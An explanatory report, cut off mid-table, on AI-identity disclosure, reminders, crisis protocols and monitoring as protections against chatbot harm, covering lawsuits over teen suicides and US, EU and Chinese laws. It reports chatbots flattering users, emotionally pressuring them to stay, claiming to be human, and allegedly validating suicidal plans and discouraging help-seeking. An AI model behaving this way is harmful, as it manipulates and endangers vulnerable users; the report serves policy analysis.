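# AI disclosure and the monitoring of long conversations as protections against chatbot harm

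## What are these measures, and which harms are they meant to prevent?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general-purpose tools that people use for homework, office work and advice. Others, called companion chatbots, can meet social needs and sustain something like a friendship or a romance over many conversations. Examples include Replika and Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. The distinction is loose, since many people confide in ChatGPT too.

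Since 2024, families have blamed chatbots for several suicides, and psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew as they talked with a chatbot. Lawmakers and operators (the companies that make chatbots available) have responded mainly by telling users, once or repeatedly, that they are talking to an AI, and by monitoring conversations for signs of danger. A different approach is to change how the chatbot behaves, which requires no action from the user.

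### How a chatbot produces a reply

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chatbot produces a reply. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the entire conversation so far, along with hidden instructions from the operator, and the model continues the text piece by piece. The model's context is everything it receives at that point. Some systems add notes from earlier conversations, which they keep in a separate memory.

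The user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies both help shape each new reply. If someone has spent two hundred messages describing a plot by his colleagues, those messages are in the context when the model writes its next answer. A chatbot can drift into a role this way over an afternoon, even though nobody has changed the program.

Training pushes in the same direction. Developers ask people to rate sample replies, then adjust the model towards the ones that score well. The usual explanation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree and flatter, is that people like to hear that they are right and so rate such replies highly. But the campaign group Public Citizen points out in *Counterfeit Companionship* that researchers have also seen sycophancy in models before this stage of training, so the ratings may not be the whole cause.

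Nothing in the procedure ends a conversation. The program answers every message, at any hour, and a user who writes short messages for a few hours a day will soon have thousands. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 users for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some products also make it harder to leave. Public Citizen cites a Harvard Business School study of 1,200 interactions in which users of six companion apps tried to say goodbye. In 37.4% of them, the app responded with emotional pressure to stay, such as by implying that the user was neglecting it.

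### The harms at issue

The simplest harm to describe is deception about who is speaking. A user may not know that they are talking to a machine, or the chatbot may deny being one. But a chatbot can also say openly that it is an AI while claiming to be conscious or in love, and this seems to matter more in the cases that people report. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that users and their relatives had sent to a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions. The most common theme among these, in 47 accounts, was a belief that the AI was conscious, and most people who believe that presumably know they are talking to an AI.

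Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort so heavily that it crowds out other people or becomes hard to give up. In a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and MIT, described by Public Citizen, participants who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and showed more dependence. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so this association doesn't establish that chatbot use caused these outcomes. Dohnány and colleagues add that a subset of very isolated participants drove the bad outcomes. There is also evidence of benefit. In a Harvard study, 15-minute conversations over a week eased loneliness, and 3% of 1,000 students who used Replika credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts.

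In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs over a long exchange. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot calls it reasonable, and the user restates it with more confidence, which adds a stronger version to the conversation the chatbot is responding to. Dohnány and colleagues tested whether this loop could arise in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user with some degree of paranoia, another played the chatbot, and a third scored each message for paranoia. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The user's influence on the chatbot (a regression coefficient of 0.45) was somewhat larger than the chatbot's influence on the user (0.37). Because no humans took part and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to feed paranoia,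 the experiment shows that the loop is possible but provides little evidence of how often real people enter it.

The most serious harm is when a chatbot encourages suicide, self-harm or violence by endorsing the idea, helping with the planning or talking the user out of seeking help. Four of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed described a death by suicide, and five described harm to others. The accounts were unverified and came from people who had sought out a place to report harm, so they can't show how common such events are or that the chatbot caused them.

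### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Two deaths have shaped the debate more than any study has. Much of what the public knows about both comes from one side's court filings.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and had exchanged romantic and sexual messages with it. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team, and his therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media for his troubles. According to Garcia, the chatbot asked him to come home to it in their last exchange, moments before his death. She also alleged that many chatbots on the platform insisted they were real people when asked.

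These allegations have not been tested at trial. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let part of the suit go ahead, but at that stage a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that they had not disclosed the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit.

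Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that when her son, Sewell, confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never said that it was not human or referred him to a human who could help. She asked Congress for crisis protocols and for age assurance, meaning ways to establish or estimate whether a user is a minor. Telling Sewell that the chatbot was not human might not have changed much on its own. In the messages that the court reproduced, he used invented names for himself and wrote to a fictional queen about getting back to her from the world he was in. He may have believed that she was real in some sense, but it seems unlikely that he thought she was a human stranger typing to him.

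Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it within months. They also allege that ChatGPT came to validate those thoughts, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. They say that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it, and that at the peak he and the chatbot exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

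The Raines also allege that OpenAI's software scored each message for the probability that it concerned self-harm. By their count, it flagged 377 messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and the rate rose from two or three a week in December to over twenty a week by April. They say that the chatbot's memory held their son's age, that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, and that the last image he uploaded, on the day he died, received a score of zero.

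OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its answer, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a system could flag hundreds of messages, recommend help a hundred times and still carry on the conversation. The parties disagree about what caused the death and what OpenAI owed its user, and no trial has yet tested either side's case.

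Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen complaints filed against the company on two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

### How many people use chatbots for company or comfort

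Survey estimates vary a great deal. Moore and colleagues and Public Citizen collect the main ones, mostly from 2025.

| Group | What respondents reported | Share | Collected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Have used AI for social companionship | 16% | Moore and colleagues |
| US adults | Have used chatbots for mental health | 24% | Moore and colleagues |
| UK adults | Use AI for "emotional purposes" every week | 8% | Moore and colleagues |
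| US teenagers | Use generative AI for emotional support | 13% | Moore and colleagues |
| US teenagers | Regularly use AI for companionship | 52% | Moore and colleagues |
| US school students | They or a friend use AI for mental health support, as a friend or as an escape | 42% | Public Citizen |

The 13% and 52% figures for American teenagers probably differ mainly because the surveys asked different questions. The 42% figure includes students who were reporting on a friend. The 52% figure comes from Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, which defined "regularly" as at least a few times a month. In the same survey, about a third of the teenagers said they had chosen to discuss something important with an AI companion instead of a person. For 21%, the conversations were as satisfying as those with real friends, and another 10% found them more satisfying.

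The shares are much smaller when measured by conversations instead of people. Anthropic reported that emotional support, advice and companionship together made up 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude. But ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by early 2026, so a small percentage can still mean millions of people. Some users say they have no one else to talk to. In a survey of 1,000 teenagers by the British charity Internet Matters, 12% of those who used AI companions said this. Among vulnerable children, such as those with disabilities or special educational needs, the figure was 23%.

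### The measures and what each one assumes

An AI-identity disclosure tells users that they are talking to an AI. It can be a line beneath the text box, a notice at the start of a conversation or a truthful answer when the user asks, and the EU and several US states now require some version of it. The rationale is that harm comes from not knowing, or forgetting, that the speaker is a machine, and that people who do know will trust it or rely on it less. That is plausible when a chatbot has deceived someone by posing as a licensed therapist. It fits Adam Raine's case badly, because his parents allege that he believed he had a genuine bond with an AI product, not that he mistook it for a person.

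A reminder repeats the disclosure during the conversation, usually at fixed intervals. It is meant to restore the user's awareness that the chatbot is an AI, which is assumed to fade as the conversation goes on. But users may be absorbed rather than forgetful, like a person watching a film who still knows that the actors are acting. In that case, a reminder could work only by breaking the absorption, and only if the user still reads it after many repetitions.

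Break prompts suggest that the user pause, and they need not mention AI. The idea is that long sessions contribute to the harm, and that the user is able to stop and has something else to turn to. Teenagers with no one else to talk to may not have that alternative. An operator can also undercut its own break prompts if its chatbot pleads with users not to leave.

Monitoring means that software or people check conversations for signs of risk, either as they happen or afterwards. Most of it is done by classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories such as "suicidal thoughts" or "none". For monitoring to protect anyone, the danger has to be visible in the text, the classifier has to detect it in time, and somebody has to act on the result. The Raines allege a failure at the last step. Dohnány and colleagues worry about detection, because existing filters catch overt statements of suicidal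 intent but are much less sensitive to beliefs that grow a little with every exchange, when no single message looks alarming.

A crisis protocol is the operator's procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and responding to them. Typically the chatbot shows a helpline number or urges the user to contact someone they trust, and some operators also pass cases to human reviewers. The protocol's success depends on people at risk revealing it in words the system can recognise, and on referrals leading to help. In the Raine case, OpenAI cites the more than 100 referrals its chatbot gave as a defence. Those referrals are also a reason to doubt that referral is enough when the same conversation continues afterwards, though we cannot tell from one death how many other users a helpline number has helped.

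Finally, developers can change the chatbot's behaviour by training it to agree less readily, refuse romantic role-play with minors, stop claiming feelings or point users towards other people. This assumes that the harm lies in what the chatbot writes and that developers can control this reliably. Dohnány and colleagues accept the first assumption to a degree, calling the balance between behaviour that deepens attachment and behaviour that keeps a boundary partly a design choice. They are less sure that developers have reliable control. Ratings of single replies are a crude measure of a user's long-term welfare, no company can test every conversation in advance, and OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges.

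Still, changing how a chatbot behaves does not depend on the user noticing a message or following advice. It may be commercially difficult, though, because some users are attached to the qualities that worry psychiatrists. Public Citizen recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people who had grown fond of the old model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers.

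## What do laws require chatbot operators to disclose, detect and report?

New York enacted the first American law on companion chatbots in May 2025, as Pluribus News reported in *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*, and California followed that October. Twelve states had such laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and the EU's general duty to disclose AI followed in August.

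The earlier state laws mostly require a notice and a crisis protocol. In autumn 2026, California and New York each added a second law that restricts how chatbots may behave with minors. The table shows the laws as of December 2026, when neither second law had taken effect.

| Law | Who is covered | First disclosure | Reminder interval | Crisis protocol | Reporting or audit | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
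| New York companion law | Users of all ages | At the start, at most once a day | Every 3 hours | Detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, refer to a crisis service | None | 5 November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Users of all ages, with extra rules for known minors | If a reasonable person would think the chatbot human; always for known minors | Every 3 hours for known minors, with a break prompt | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, refer users at risk | Annual report to the state from 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2026; extra rules for minors end 1 January 2027 |
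| California SB 1119 | Under-18s, and everyone if the operator does not determine ages | Yes | "Periodically", with no fixed interval | Referral; if danger is imminent, notice to a parent or a direct link to a crisis line | Risk assessment before release; independent audits, generally from 2029 | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 July 2027 |
| New York S9051B | Under-18s, and anyone the operator has not found to be an adult | None, but the chatbot may not pose as human | None | None of its own | None | 1 January 2027 |
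| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Anyone who interacts directly with an AI system | By the first interaction, unless obvious | None | None | None | 2 August 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Users in China of services offering continuing emotional interaction | Yes | Every 2 hours, about time spent; an AI-identity reminder on signs of dependence | Calm the user, intervene, contact a guardian or emergency contact | Safety assessment filed with provincial regulators | 15 July 2026 |

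### Which chatbots count as companions

Some legislatures define a companion chatbot by its purpose and others by its abilities. The choice largely decides whether a law covers ChatGPT.

New York's first law takes the narrower approach. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these features with "and", so a product that lacks one arguably falls outside it. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Replika plainly fits the definition, but OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT does not, even when a user confides in it every night.

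The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The definition covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law exempts bots used only for customer service and similar business purposes, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis, that the definition probably captures some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as companions.

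Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader still. They cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses, according to Tobey and colleagues.

There is a good argument for the wider definitions. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, concludes that there is no meaningful legal distinction between AI companions and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. The risks come from the language model and features such as sycophancy, which both kinds of product share. A law that depended on how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT might well not have applied to Adam Raine, who first used it for schoolwork.

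### New York's reminder and California's SB 243

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users of all ages, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though one opening notice a day is enough, and repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice does not have to mention taking a break.

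California's SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours that tells users the chatbot is artificial and suggests a break, but only for users whom the operator knows to be minors.

Neither law defines a continuing interaction, so operators have to decide whether the three-hour count restarts when a user takes a twenty-minute break. If it does, even someone who used a chatbot as heavily as Adam Raine might never reach three hours if the use were spread over several sittings.

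An adult in California may see no disclosure. SB 243 requires one only if a reasonable person using the chatbot "would be misled to believe" that they were talking to a human, so it doesn't protect an unusually credulous or confused user who is deceived when a reasonable person wouldn't be. An app that introduces itself as an AI friend on its opening screen probably needs no further notice. An operator whose chatbots claim to be real people, as Megan Garcia alleged of many on Character.AI, would be more likely to have to disclose. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose regardless of this test.

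Those extra rules apply only to users the operator "knows" are minors. SB 243 does not require operators to find out how old their users are, so a company that never asks may know of few minors among its users. However, every operator must warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

Both states also forbid operators from offering a chatbot without a crisis protocol. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. California's protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. In practice, the referral requires detection too. California also requires the operator to publish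 the protocol's details on its website.

Neither statute sets an accuracy standard for detection, requires a person to look at the conversation, or specifies what should happen if the user continues it after the referral. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, ChatGPT was already giving the kind of referral that both laws now require.

From 1 July 2027, Californian operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. But a count of referrals is hard to interpret by itself. A rise could mean that more users are in danger, that the operator has made its classifier more sensitive, or that the product has gained users. Under the statute, the report may "include only"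 the listed items, so operators can't use it to say how many users they have, how many alerts were false or what happened to anyone after a referral.

The reporting section also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" without defining the phrase. Clinicians use tested questionnaires for this purpose, but a classifier works differently because it reads chat messages instead of a patient's answers to set questions. An operator might meet the requirement by comparing its classifier's results with clinicians' judgements, though a court could require more or less. Outsiders may find compliance hard to check, because the reports must describe the detection protocols but need not give their error rates.

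The two states also enforce their laws differently. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund. California lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### The other state laws

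Of the ten other state laws that Tobey and colleagues compare, only Hawaii's is already in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. JCOTS counted sixteen states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, but its count covers chatbot laws in general, including those of several states that regulate only chatbots offering mental health care.

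All twelve companion laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Some states require only a notice at the start, while others require repeated or permanent notices. Several extend the crisis protocol to other dangers, such as violence towards others or eating disorders.

Washington has the strictest rule on identity. Operators there must prevent a chatbot from expressly presenting itself as human to any user, whereas several other states require this only for minors. An operator that posts a notice saying its chatbot is an AI would still break Washington's law if the chatbot claimed to be a human nurse.

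Under Oregon's law, if a user keeps talking about suicide after receiving a helpline number, the operator must provide "additional intervention" and use clinical best practices and expertise to decide what form it takes. New York's and California's laws don't specify what to do in this situation. Colorado and Georgia also require a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. A duty to escalate could have mattered in the Raine case. Its effect will depend on what the further step is, since a second helpline message might satisfy a lenient reading of the law.

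Tobey and colleagues write that only one other law, Hawaii's, refers to clinical practice even indirectly, by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. California's SB 243 contains the same phrase, so at least three laws make such a reference.

The protections for minors differ most in how operators are supposed to know who is a minor. Most of the laws apply when the operator knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable methods of estimating it, though Georgia limits this duty according to the risk that the product will generate sexually explicit content. Connecticut, unusually, forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot at all if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Most other states require only reasonable measures to prevent particular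 outputs, which is a much easier standard to meet because nobody can fully predict a chatbot's replies.

### California's turn to design rules

States have focused on minors for political as well as moral reasons. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because of this. The two laws of autumn 2026 follow the same pattern, giving children protections well beyond notices but changing little for adults.

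Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces SB 243's special rules for minors with a new chapter. The chapter begins with age assurance, under which an operator must either determine each user's age or apply the main protections for children to everyone.

Eichen and Leong explain that another Californian law requires operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to send apps a signal giving one of four age brackets. A chatbot app can rely on that signal. A web browser may not send one, and the operator must then meet the standard of California's 2024 social media law, for which the attorney general is still writing regulations. The proposed regulations allow facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm a user's age group without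 revealing anything else, but they do not accept a user's own statement of age.

If an operator admits children, it must set these defaults, which only a parent can change:

- no memory of earlier conversations for use in later ones, with a partial exception for users aged 16 and 17;
- no push notifications;
- a limit of one hour for a single continuous session;
- a limit of two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots.

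An operator that chooses not to determine users' ages must apply these defaults to adults too and cannot lift them until it knows the user is not a child. Few companies will want to limit paying adults to two hours a day, so most will presumably check ages or exclude children.

The exception for older teenagers treats long conversations as a technical hazard. An operator can turn on memory by default for these users only if it has effective protection against its safety measures degrading. The statute's examples include stopping the chatbot from using memory to extend earlier exchanges on dangerous topics and limiting the number of turns in a conversation.

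SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing fourteen things with a child. These include encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and using flattery out of proportion to the context. The Raine and Garcia families allege several of these in their complaints.

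The crisis protocol is more demanding than SB 243's. An operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must either notify the parent through a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Because the operator may choose, the law does not guarantee that a parent will be told in time. An operator that learns of a child's death or serious self-harm based on the conversations must inform a parent where practicable, and must keep records of conversations indicating serious self-harm or its risk for at least three years.

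Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children, record how it tested for them and take steps to reduce them. Outside auditors will then check compliance. The first audit of existing products is due by 1 January 2029, with another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably covers many smaller companion apps. The operator must publish a high-level summary of each audit and send a more detailed one to the attorney general. The attorney general can obtain the report itself "for cause" but must keep it confidential.

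Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents on their behalf, can also sue over violations of the main safety requirements.

#### The gap in the first half of 2027

SB 1119 repeals SB 243's rules for minors without a delayed date, so the repeal takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. The section containing the replacement disclosure, crisis rules and time limits doesn't become operative until 1 July. For the six months in between, no Californian statute on companion chatbots will require a three-hour reminder or a break prompt for minors. The unconditional disclosure to minors and the duty to take measures against sexually explicit material also lapse.

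SB 243's general rules will still apply during those months. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI where a reasonable person would be misled, and they must have a crisis protocol. The new age-assurance duty is not delayed either, so companies may have to determine which users are children half a year before most of the protections for children begin. The gap in protection may be small in practice, because an operator that already sends reminders to users in New York has little reason to turn them off in California, although these laws would allow it to.

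From July, the operator must repeat the AI notice "periodically during extended interactions", in language suitable for a child, and provide reminders about usage. The three-hour rule doesn't return, but the one-hour session limit would end most conversations before a three-hour reminder was due. The lack of a fixed interval matters more if a parent has lifted that limit.

### New York's ban on twelve features

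New York's second law, S9051B, makes certain chatbot behaviour unlawful but does not require a risk assessment or an audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, developed the bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers far more products than New York's first chatbot law. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which includes ChatGPT. A research or productivity tool is exempt only if it is unable to respond on other topics, so marketing a product as one of these tools isn't enough to exempt it.

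With minors, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a real or fictional person or character that is human, alive or has feelings;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- present replies as its own opinions or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user or behave sycophantically;
- ask unsolicited questions about the user's emotions;
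- use personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
- deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings;
- simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help;
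- put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails;
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

Operators may offer these features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Until more specific regulations are in force, operators must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't require government identification or that lets the user remain anonymous to the operator. They can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. They must delete the information after the check. LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare, because the law takes effect nine weeks after its signing.

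The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. If each prohibited reply counts as a violation, the total could be very large.

The main objection is vagueness. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who asks where ordinary responsiveness stops and prohibited behaviour starts. Read literally, the first item would stop a 15-year-old from interviewing a chatbot playing Napoleon for a history lesson, and the second might apply to a chatbot that acts as a tutor. New York also bans flattery outright, while California's parallel rule requires reasonable measures against flattery that is disproportionate to the context.

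In *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) argued against the bill on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. He objected that the bill was vague, that it covered teenagers as well as children under 13, and that it conflicted with New York's existing companion law. The final text leaves the older law in force, so operators must comply with both. They must keep detecting suicidal thoughts while limiting how the chatbot asks about feelings and what it remembers.

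The limit on memory is more worrying because a teenager's danger may become clear only over several weeks, as the Raines say their son's did. A system that can't use yesterday's messages about a user's mental health will have trouble recognising a pattern. SB 1119 allows for this by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. S9051B's twelve-hour rule has no such exception. A court might decide that the rule covers only what the chatbot uses in its replies and not what separate monitoring software uses, but the wording is unclear.

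### Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. The best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require age verification. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every thirty minutes, six times as often as New York requires. At the end of October 2026, the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. For now, the disclosures an American user sees depend mainly on the state they live in and on whether the operator applies one state's rules everywhere.

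### The European Union

In the EU, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers any AI system intended to interact directly with people, whether it is a companion or a bank's help desk. The provider must design the system so that people are told clearly, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

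The EU does not require the notice if the fact that the user is interacting with an AI would be obvious, given the circumstances and context, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". It also exempts some systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. The first exception resembles California's reasonable-person test, under which an adult gets a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person. But the EU requires the notice by default, so a provider that leaves it out has to be confident that the exception applies.

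A company could fairly argue that people who download an app advertised as an "AI girlfriend" don't need to be told it is an AI. That argument is weaker for a realistic voice on the telephone or a character in a group chat. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, add that providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant to interact with them. A nine-year-old, for example, may not recognize an AI that would be obvious to an adult.

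Article 50(1) requires no reminder after the first disclosure, no crisis protocol and no report on either. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Another article of the Act prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator could try to apply that ban to a companion chatbot that pressures users to stay, but it would have to prove both the distortion and the harm.

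### China

China requires more monitoring than any of the American laws or the EU's Article 50(1). The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued their final rules in April 2026, after a public consultation on a draft (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had observed that the draft's effect would depend heavily on its scope. The draft covered human-like AI that engages in "emotional interaction", which might have meant only companion apps or nearly every chatbot.

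The final version is narrower. It applies to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. It doesn't cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research if they involve no such interaction.

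Article 18 keeps the draft's two-hour reminder. After every two hours of continuous use, the operator must remind the user, in the chat or with a pop-up, to pay attention to the time spent. In the full text this reminder applies to all users, although an English summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), links it to signs of dependence. When a user does show such signs, the operator must also give a separate, prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI. A Chinese operator therefore has to look for excessive dependence to know when to send that second reminder, whereas an operator in New York needs only a timer to schedule its reminders.

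The crisis rules require more than referral. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If there is a clear threat to life or health, such as a suicide attempt, or the user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the operator must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This requirement covers adults too. To make such contact possible, operators must collect users' ages and contact details at registration. An isolated adult may find this safer than a helpline number, or may stop confiding in the chatbot because of it.

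Operators may not offer minors virtual relatives or romantic partners. They need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also provide a mode for minors with time limits, recurring reminders of reality and safety alerts for parents. For users of every age, the rules prohibit excessive flattery that induces dependence and damages real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. The rules also serve political ends. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) lists content that incites subversion of the state first among the prohibited activities.

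An operator must file a safety assessment with its provincial regulator when it launches a service or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how the service identifies and responds to people in crisis, how long people use it, and how old they are. App stores must check that operators have filed the assessment. None of the American laws described here requires operators to tell a regulator how long people use their services.

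Some effects were visible within weeks. Zhong (2026) tried several apps for *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, and found that EVE and MoMood now required a real name, an identity number and an emergency contact from anyone claiming to be an adult. Some platforms blocked minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Yao Rong, an education professor Zhong interviewed, argued that adding pop-ups and a mode for minors doesn't necessarily fulfil a company's responsibilities. Yao said it also matters whether the product's design draws users into continuing and whether the company acts effectively once it finds a risk.

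The fines are small compared with those in Europe. Where other laws set no penalty, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even if a violation has endangered someone's life and caused harm. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would be a far greater loss for a large operator.

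## Does telling people they are talking to an AI change its effect on them?

Researchers usually test disclosure by giving everyone the same chatbot and varying only the label. In the most relevant experiments, a plain statement that the chatbot is an AI changed almost nothing, apparently because nearly everyone already knew. Disclosure can do more for people who would otherwise believe they were talking to a human.

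### A sycophantic chatbot under four labels

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about an ambiguous conflict from their own lives, such as having left someone out or got involved in someone else's business. The chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. After eight turns, participants rated the chatbot and reported how far they thought they were in the right and whether they thought they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

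Every group except the control group saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another warned that the chatbot was AI and might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The third added that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of −0.18 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd.

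| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief in being in the right | Intention to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
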